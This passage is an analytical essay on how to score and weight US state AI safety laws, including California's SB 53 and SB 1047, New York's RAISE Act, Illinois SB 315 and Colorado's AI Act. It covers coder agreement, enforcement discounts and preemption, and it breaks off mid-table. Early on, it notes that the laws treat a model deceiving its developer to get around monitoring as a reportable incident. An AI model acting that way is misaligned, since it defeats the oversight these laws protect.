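The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Each requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how they test for dangerous capabilities, what they do about the results, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they handle risks from models they use only internally.

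Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and regularly send the state government summaries of their assessments of internal use. They must report critical safety incidents, including physical injury from the theft or loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

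California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act became weaker after its passage. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amended version, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals and replaces the earlier text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million,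 and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum first fine fell from 2 percent of revenue to 0.2 percent, which lowers the penalty score from 2 to 1.

The final act also drops the whistleblower protections and outside audits that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In exchange, it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and lets the department write further rules.

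Illinois kept the audit requirement, so from 2028 large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Scorers should read a law's duties and fines together, as the Illinois law shows. It requires any developer above the computing threshold to report critical incidents within 72 hours, whatever its revenue, but its fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't face those fines.

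John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The rubric is consistent with this view. It gives a ban more points than a reporting requirement because a ban changes more if everyone complies, whether for better or worse.

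### Five laws scored

For comparison, the table also includes typical examples of two common kinds of state law, rather than particular statutes. One creates a study task force, and the other makes it a crime to share a sexual deepfake of a real person without consent.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study task force | Its own members | Meet and write a report | Nobody | None |
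| Deepfake crime | Everyone in the state | Don't share the images | Nobody until a victim complains | Prison |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those above $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, internal-use summaries, whistleblower protection | A state office receives reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same, without whistleblower protection; incident reports within 72 hours | A state office that can also write rules | $1 million, then $3 million |
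| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same as California; incident reports within 72 hours | Independent auditors, and a state agency that receives reports | $1 million, then $3 million |

The duty to follow the framework earns 2 points, and California's other four duties earn 1 each, for a total of 6. The coverage figures are illustrative.

| Law | Duties | Checking | Penalty | Total points | Coverage | Content score |
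|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study task force | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deepfake crime | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| California SB 53 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0.8 | 8.0 |

A task force can be useful even if it scores zero. Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026) notes that a bipartisan task force in the US House of Representatives produced 66 findings and 85 recommendations on AI in December 2024. None of them changed anybody's legal duties. If legislators later turn a recommendation into a bill, the bill gets its own score.

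The deepfake score applies only to deepfakes. In a study of catastrophic risk, its relevance is 0, so it adds nothing to the total.

The three frontier laws shouldn't simply add up to 20.8, because they place almost the same duties on the same companies. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as what appears to be "an intentionally coordinated set". A developer that already publishes a framework for California can use much the same document in New York. It is more accurate to score each law by what it adds to those before it:

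| Law, in order of signing | Points it adds | Added score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 1, for an office that can write rules | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1, for independent audits | 0.8 | 8.0 |

This probably undervalues the later laws a little, because the rubric gives no credit for New York's shorter reporting deadline or for the protection a second state's law provides if the first state repeals the same duty. But the total is much closer to 8 than to 20.8. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. A raw count would add one for each of these bills that passed, but this method would add almost nothing unless they contained new duties.

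### When two careful coders disagree

A second person applying the same rubric could reasonably reach different scores, even after reading every word.

Raters could disagree about the framework duty in SB 315. The law firm Akerman compares the act to federal securities law, because it makes developers disclose their approach to safety and leaves the public to judge it. On that reading, the duty is a disclosure requirement and earns 1 point. But the act also requires developers to comply with their published frameworks and lets the Attorney General seek fines if they don't. A company that promised not to release a model with a certain capability, and then released it, would have broken the law. That supports 2 points, although a company could avoid violations by promising very little.

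Coders could also disagree about the audits. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the auditors confirm that companies comply with their own standards but don't have to decide whether those standards are good enough. A coder might therefore give the audits 2 points instead of 3.

Coders can disagree most about coverage because nobody can observe it. Suppose Coder A uses the scores above, and Coder B gives the framework 1 point, the audits 2, and the frontier laws a coverage of 0.6. Coder B also thinks that most people who share sexual deepfakes are identifiable classmates or former partners, and so raises the coverage for deepfakes to 0.6.

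| Law | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Study task force | 0 | 0 |
| Deepfake crime | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| California SB 53 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 8.0 | 4.8 |

The correlation between the two sets of scores is high, at 0.85, but it only measures whether the scores rise and fall together. Coder B's score for SB 315 is 40 percent lower than Coder A's. Coder B scores the deepfake crime the same as SB 53, while Coder A scores it less than half as high. The coders should compare the scores themselves as well as the correlation.

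For yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a law contains a mandate, the usual mistake is to report the percentage of cases in which the coders agree. That percentage can be high by chance when most bills have no mandate. Suppose two coders read 100 bills, and each finds a mandate in 10. If they agree on 5 bills with a mandate and 85 without, they agree on 90 percent of the bills. But if each had picked 10 bills at random, they would still have agreed on 82 percent on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9).

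Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The coders' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The coders agree on only 5 of the 15 bills in which at least one found a mandate. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for numerical scores and more than two coders. Krippendorff advises relying on data that score at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions from scores between about 0.67 and 0.8.

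Agreement between ratings doesn't show that they are right. Running the same language model twice might produce nearly identical ratings that overstate what a law covers in the same way. The coders should work separately and not know which totals would support the analyst's argument.

It helps if the coders first try the rubric on about 20 laws, discuss their differences, and rewrite any question that caused repeated trouble. They then score the remaining laws independently. The analyst should report how closely those scores agreed before any discussion, since coders who talk until they agree will always appear reliable.

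Coders will still disagree somewhat, and the analyst can reflect this by giving the total as a range. Dividing every score by the score of a reference law narrows that range when coders disagree in the same direction. If SB 53 is set at 10, SB 315 gets 12.5 from Coder A and 11.4 from Coder B, a much smaller gap than between their original scores of 8.0 and 4.8. Dividing doesn't resolve the disagreement over the deepfake crime law, which gets 4.4 from one coder and 10 from the other, because they disagree about how that law compares with SB 53.

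## Adjusting for enforcement, money and later changes

Both coders scored the New York and Illinois frontier laws as if companies already had to obey them, but as of December 2026 neither law is in effect. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, and the Illinois audits start a year later. The enforcement discount, the last factor in the formula, corrects for this kind of gap between a law's text and its effect.

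Three things reduce a law's effect after the governor signs it, so it helps to estimate them separately:

discount = time in force × survival × compliance

- **Time in force** is the share of the period under study in which the duties apply.
- **Survival** is the chance that the duties escape repeal, court orders and federal preemption during that period.
- **Compliance** is the share of the required change that companies actually make.

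A law whose duties apply for 30 of the 36 months under study, with an 80 percent chance of survival and 70 percent compliance, gets an adjustment factor of 0.83 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.47. A total of binding policy on a single day needs only the compliance factor, because a law that isn't in force already has a stage weight of 0.

### What an analyst can observe

| Input | Where to look | Part of the discount |
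|---|---|---|
| Effective date | The statute and every later amendment | Time in force |
| Named enforcer | The statute | Compliance |
| Staff and appropriation | Budget bills, agency reports, job advertisements | Compliance |
| Power to inspect | The statute for the power, agency reports for its use | Compliance |
| Reports received | Agency summaries | Compliance |
| Actions brought | Attorney general's announcements, court dockets | Compliance |
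| Court orders | Court dockets | Survival, or time in force once a judge has ruled |

The rubric for content has already given points for a power to inspect, so the discount should reflect only whether officials use it.

Nobody can observe compliance directly, so the analyst needs starting values for it and should fix them before scoring any law. Reasonable values are 0.2 if nobody can enforce the law, 0.5 if it has a named enforcer that shows no sign of activity, 0.7 if the enforcer has staff and open investigations, and 0.9 if the enforcer has won penalties or changed a company's conduct. These are judgments, and compliance can be high without any enforcement if customers or insurers insist on it.

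A lack of enforcement cases is hard to interpret. An attorney general who has brought none may be overseeing ten companies that all obey the law, or may never have checked. The reports the office receives help show which is true. The lack of cases is reassuring if companies regularly send in incident reports and officials follow them up, but not if thousands of businesses use AI to make decisions about people and none has ever reported a problem.

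### Colorado's AI law, year by year

Colorado's SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, was the first US law to put broad duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It required them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite expressing "reservations", the privacy group EPIC notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

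The law was to take effect in February 2026. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular session of 2025, and that August legislators moved the date to June 30, 2026. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, making six constitutional claims (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*). The US Justice Department joined the suit later that month. On May 14 Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower one effective January 1, 2027. The 2024 act will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

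The new law covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers. It still requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers some rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

Suppose a study of discrimination covers 2026 to 2028, and the analyst gives the 2024 act a content score of 10 and its replacement a score of 5. The dates below are real, but the scores, survival chances and compliance figures are illustrative.

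| Date of count | Start date then in law | Content | Time in force | Survival | Compliance | Expected policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | February 1, 2026 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| End of 2025 | June 30, 2026 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| December 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

An index that scored the law in 2024 and never updated the score would still show 5.4, more than three times the current figure. Even if the analyst gives the new law an 8 for content, expected policy is 2.6, less than half the 2024 score.

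The error is worse for binding policy. An index that counts laws from the date they are signed would credit Colorado with a law in force at the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026, when the correct weight is 0 each time. A raw count is even less accurate, because a tracker could list Colorado's original act, its postponement and its replacement as three AI laws enacted in three years, although companies have not yet had to follow any of them. A weight of 0 slightly understates the effect, because some companies will have begun preparing for the 2024 act before its repeal.

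Survival falls to 0.6 at the end of 2025 because the president had by then ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. It rises again after the rewrite, which met many of the critics' demands, but stays below 1. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's suit could still delay the new law.

Compliance drops to 0.6 in the last row because of how Colorado plans to enforce the new law. When the state's Department of Law published draft rules on October 6, 2026, it said in a cover letter that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement doesn't bind future decisions and leaves "egregious" undefined. The Chamber wants at least a year's delay after the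 final rules. An analyst shouldn't put too much weight on the letter either, since the attorney general could change course at any time.

Accounts of the lawsuit differ on how enforcement was halted, which affects the score. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on April 27 that blocked enforcement. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on an injunction. Both may describe the same event, if the judge approved the parties' agreement. The analyst has to read the order itself, because an order protecting every company would suspend the whole law, while a promise to one company leaves nearly all of it in force.

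### Revoked, postponed and narrowed rules

President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 just under 15 months after Biden signed it, and it remains revoked. In a five-year study starting at the signing, its time in force is about 15 ÷ 60, or 0.25.

An analyst in 2023 could not have known that but could have made a better guess than 1. If the next president was equally likely to come from either party, and only one from the other party would revoke the order, and do so at once, the order would apply for an average of 37.5 of the 60 months (15 plus half of the remaining 45). That gives 0.63. A statute with the same content should get a higher figure because a new president can't repeal it alone.

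A postponement lowers a law's weight less than a revocation does if the new date holds. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, postpones them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Over five years from the original date, the first delay removes 16 of 60 months, so the time in force is 44/60, or 0.73.

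That figure applies only to those duties. The act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025 and its duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, so discounting the whole act would give it too little weight. The postponed duties should also have a survival chance below 1, because a delay gives opponents more time to seek further changes. Colorado's legislators, for example, postponed their law before they replaced it.

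By contrast, New York's RAISE Act lost strength when the amendments of March 2026 changed its text. Its content score already reflects that loss, so a discount for "narrowing" would count it twice. The discount still needs the correct start date, because an index that recorded the act when Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 has now counted it for a year in which it imposed no binding duties.

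### What is known about the frontier laws

Of the three state frontier laws, only California's SB 53 has an enforcement record, and it is a limited one. The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would say only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called a breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires little more than adopting a safety plan of the company's choice and being honest about it.

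California Attorney General Rob Bonta became more active in the summer. In August he announced a formal investigation into an incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and in late September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The suit also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

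Public nuisance and deception are older legal grounds that a state can sue on without any AI statute. The suit therefore counts as an action under SB 53 only if the complaint also alleges a breach of that law. Either way, it is good evidence that California has an enforcer willing to sue a frontier developer, which should make other developers more careful. The suit also shows that every count of AI laws is incomplete, because general laws on nuisance and consumer protection may also constrain developers but never appear on a tracker.

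There is no public count yet of the incident reports developers have filed. Developers and members of the public submit them through a portal linked from the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The public can't obtain the reports through records requests. The office will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with parts removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The office must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must start reporting on whistleblower disclosures, according to National Law Review.

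If the first of those summaries lists three incidents and the second lists nine, developers may have had three times as many failures or may have become better at reporting them. Zero would be the most worrying number if other sources had described incidents that year.

The office in New York's Department of Financial Services and the Illinois agency that will receive reports have no enforcement record because their laws have not taken effect. No staff or budget figures were found for either, or for the people who handle SB 53 in California.

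For SB 53, an analyst might set compliance at 0.6. The investigation and the lawsuit put this above the starting value for an inactive enforcer, but it is below the value for an enforcer known to be using the law itself. The combined binding score for the three frontier laws also depends on the date. Before adjusting for compliance, it is 6.4 in 2026, rises to 7.2 in January 2027 when New York's law starts, and reaches the full 8.0 when the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

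### Budgets and staff

Some analysts would skip these estimates and weight laws by the money that legislators give them. This weight is hard to fake, because a legislature that spends $5 million on an AI enforcement office can't spend that money on schools. Money is also measured on a ratio scale, unlike most scores.

Budget weights count only what the state pays. Under SB 53, the state pays for a reporting portal and some officials and lawyers, while developers pay for the frameworks, tests and reports. Suppose one state spends $50 million on AI training for workers and another spends $1 million enforcing a frontier safety law. Budget weights would count the first state 50 times as heavily, although its training program places no duty on anyone.

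Weighting by budget can also raise a law's score because of spending unrelated to its safety rules. SB 53 sets up a group to design CalCompute, a public cloud platform for AI research, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. If the state later builds the platform, it could cost far more than enforcing the safety rules, and a budget weight would then raise SB 53's score without any change in safety.

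An agency can also enforce a new law with its existing staff, in which case no appropriation appears anywhere.

Enforcement money is more useful as part of the compliance estimate than as a separate weight, and it should be compared with the number of companies that officials have to watch. Two full-time officials could follow ten frontier developers closely. If ten officials had to oversee 50,000 employers, landlords and insurers under a law like Colorado's, each would cover 5,000, and enforcement would depend almost entirely on complaints. Weighting by budget would still score the second office five times higher than the first.

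### Preemption as a survival probability

Federal preemption is the largest threat to state AI laws, but so far Congress has not enacted it. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on these laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* notes that the order can't repeal a statute and that it spares laws on child safety, data center permits and government purchasing. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the agency has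 no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Courts have ruled in only a few cases. A federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images, and xAI has appealed. *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on the lawsuit tracker AI Challenge Watch, shows that the judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and didn't discuss whether the ban was constitutional. The ruling therefore gives little information about other laws. Another court denied xAI an injunction against a California law on disclosing training data, and that case is also on appeal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

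U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in June 2026 that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act followed on July 23. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in those areas. The three state frontier laws mainly cover the same areas, but the word "new" leaves room to argue over whether the bar would apply to laws that states have already passed.

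*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress doesn't pass by January 3, 2027 will die, and Democrats will then control the House. In November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones.

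The distinction between a floor and a ceiling matters more to the weight than whether a bill passes. Under a floor, a weaker state duty disappears only because a stronger federal one replaces it, so no protection is lost. A ceiling that blocks stronger state rules can cause a real loss, though the federal duties offset part of it. For each threat, then, the analyst should multiply the chance that it happens by the share of the law's effect that would be lost without replacement. Illustrative numbers for SB 53 through the end of 2028 are:

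| Threat | Chance | Share of effect lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law that sets a floor | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Federal law that sets a ceiling | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Court order | 15% | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Repeal or weakening by California legislators | 10% | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The survival probability is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.86. With a content score of 6.4 and compliance of 0.6, SB 53's expected policy is 6.4 × 0.86 × 0.6, or 3.3. If any one of these events would end the whole law, the survival probability would be 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.585, and expected policy would be about 2.2. Multiplying assumes that the events are independent, which is only roughly true because a federal law would end some of the lawsuits.

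Published forecasts can inform these chances, but their questions rarely match what the analyst needs. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 38 percent in November 2025 and 24 percent in March 2026. Few people were betting, and any law that preempts even some kinds of AI regulation would count. Another Manifold market, on whether federal law will preempt SB 53 by November 2028, stood at 50 percent, but its only trader had bought and then sold the same stake, so the figure carries no information.

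A forecast can produce a large error in a law's weight if it answers a different question from the one the weight depends on. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, asked in *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) whether a court would stop California from enforcing any part of SB 53. In February 2026 the site's forecasters put the chance at 72 percent. Even a temporary order against one minor provision would have counted as a yes. Treating the forecast as the chance of losing the whole law would set survival at 0.28, but if the typical order removed a tenth of the law's effect, survival would be about 0.93. No order blocking any part of SB 53 has come to light.

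The threat of preemption can also weaken a law, even if preemption never happens. Colorado's legislators rewrote their act when no court had ruled on the suits against it and Congress had passed no preemption law. An analyst who considered only whether Congress would preempt the act or a court would strike it down would have overestimated its chance of survival. The estimate in the row for repeal or weakening should therefore rise with federal pressure. Many states have resisted that pressure, however. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June, six months after the order, that states were increasingly regulating AI.

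These estimates go out of date quickly, so each law needs a review at least once a year and again whenever it takes effect, legislators amend it, a judge rules on it or officials publish enforcement figures. The analyst should add a new dated score each time and keep the old ones. Without the old scores, a reader at the end of 2026 would see only a modest Colorado law and miss that legislators had replaced a strong one before it took effect.

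## Giving credit to vetoed and failed bills: California's SB 1047

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. The formula for expected policy gives a vetoed bill a probability of 0, and therefore a weight of 0. But parts of SB 1047 are now law in three states, so an analyst has to decide whether to give the bill some credit for those laws.

### From introduction to veto

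State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write and follow a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and the bill banned release if the risk was unreasonable.

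The bill would also have required the developer to hire an outside auditor and send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance each year, and to report any safety incident within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer planned to train one, and be able to cut off the customer's access.

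The Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model whose computing cost $100 million, the limits were $10 million and $30 million. These fines applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

Legislators weakened some parts of the bill and strengthened others. In the version that the California Assembly analysed in June 2024, developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk, and a new Frontier Model Division would accredit auditors. The final bill required only "reasonable care" and had no such division. It also dropped a requirement that developers and computing providers publish their prices. But it brought the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

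The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and two Assembly committees approved it 8 to 0 and 9 to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The full Assembly passed it on August 28. Fortune (2024) reported that vote as 41 to 9, but FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 votes in favour, probably because members added theirs after the first tally. Both figures are below the 54 votes needed to override a veto.

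Newsom's stated objections were largely about which systems the bill covered. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and promised to work with legislators on a new approach. The same day, he announced that leading AI experts would help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

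### The working group and SB 53

Newsom then set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report in June 2025.

The report advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking, and recommended that developers disclose their safety tests. It also recommended incident reporting, independent evaluation of models, and whistleblower protections that cover dangers as well as lawbreaking.

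Wiener introduced SB 53 five months before the report came out and later amended it to follow many of these recommendations. In September 2025 the California Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". For about two months that summer, the bill would have required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns.

SB 53 did not fix the problem Newsom had emphasised. It kept the computing threshold and applied its main duties only to developers with large revenues, so it excluded small developers even more clearly than SB 1047 did. Trade groups pointed this out, and could quote the working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. SB 53 differed more from SB 1047 in how much it demanded of the companies it covered. Anyone relying on the veto message to predict the next bill would have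 expected wider coverage.

### What the later laws kept

New York's RAISE Act began as a stronger bill than the one Governor Hochul signed. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, wrote in a memo that AI labs should have a safety plan, get a third party to review it, disclose major incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks. Legislators removed the outside audits and the whistleblower section before the bill passed, according to MultiState. The version they sent to the governor still banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

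New York Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its text with that of California's SB 53. She and Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, then agreed on "chapter amendments", a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill as passed and legislators pass a second bill with the agreed changes. The changes removed the release ban and the coverage of distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones).

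In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act as SB 3312 in February 2026. Legislators later replaced the entire text of another bill, SB 315, and gave it the same title (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*). Counting SB 3312 as a failure and SB 315 as a success would count one proposal twice.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
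|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write one before training and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, from 2028 |
| Ban on release if risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | Removed after passage | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Safety employees | None in the act | Safety employees |
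| Liability | Fines based on computing cost; damages | Fines up to $1 million | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Dropped | None | None |
| Duties on compute providers | Customer checks and ability to cut off access | None | None | None |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Dropped before passage | Dropped before passage | Yearly from 2028 |

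SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's documentation and reporting duties but dropped the ones that could stop a company from releasing or running a model. According to the California Assembly, one draft of SB 53 required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, not to have that ability. The September version dropped the disclosure requirement too.

Provisions with the same name can also differ in strength. SB 1047 would have required a report of any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 and the Illinois law, a theft must be reported only if it leads to death or injury. An analyst who checked only whether each law requires incident reports would therefore overstate how much of SB 1047 survived.

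Secondary sources can introduce errors into a table like this. The California Assembly's comparison credits the RAISE Act with whistleblower protections, but its footnote links to version A of the bill. The legislature passed version B, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois added an anonymous internal reporting process to California's protections, but SB 53 already has one.

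The best evidence that one bill descends from another is shared wording. SB 1047 and Illinois's SB 315 both call for auditors to assess internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". In SB 1047 the lead auditor certifies "the results of the auditor", apparently a drafting error, and SB 315 has the same clause with the error corrected. Both also give developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

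Shared wording does not prove that SB 1047 was the source. All these laws use a threshold of more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", but so did President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which came before them. An analyst should therefore look for older versions of a clause before crediting a failed bill with it.

### Three scoring rules

Scoring SB 1047 with the same rubric as the later laws gives a high total:

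| Part of SB 1047 | Points |
|---|---|
| Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | 4 |
| Safety protocol, protection against theft, shutdown capability, customer checks (2 each) | 8 |
| Incident reports, compliance statements, whistleblower protection (1 each) | 3 |
| Outside audits | 3 |
| Fines | 2 |
| **Total** | **20** |

The fine gets 2 points because $10 million is 2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. A start-up could owe a larger share, which would normally score 3, but the fine is weaker because it depends on harm or an imminent threat. With the same illustrative coverage of 0.8 as the later laws, SB 1047 has a content score of 16. SB 53 scores 6.4, and the three enacted laws together score 8.0 after their overlap is removed.

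Giving SB 1047 zero credit makes the total for frontier laws 8.0. This is correct for binding policy, because no developer has ever had to obey the bill.

If SB 1047 gets credit as if it had been enacted, it scores 16 and the total rises to 24. Two thirds of that total then comes from a bill with no legal force. A state could also raise its total every year by passing a strong bill for its governor to veto.

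SB 1047 gets credit for the parts of later laws that came from it. In SB 53, the analyst might trace the framework (2 points), incident reports (1), whistleblower protection (1) and fines (1) to SB 1047. These make up 5 of SB 53's 8 points, or 4.0 after adjusting for coverage. The transparency reports and summaries of internal use fit the working group's report better, so SB 1047 gets no credit for them. It also gets none for New York's rule-writing office, which came out of the deal with Hochul. The audits in Illinois trace to SB 1047 and add 0.8, for a total of 4.8.

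Some of those provisions might have become law without SB 1047. If the chance is 50 percent, the credit falls by half, to 2.4.

The third rule can count the same effect twice:

| Rule | SB 1047 | Three later laws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
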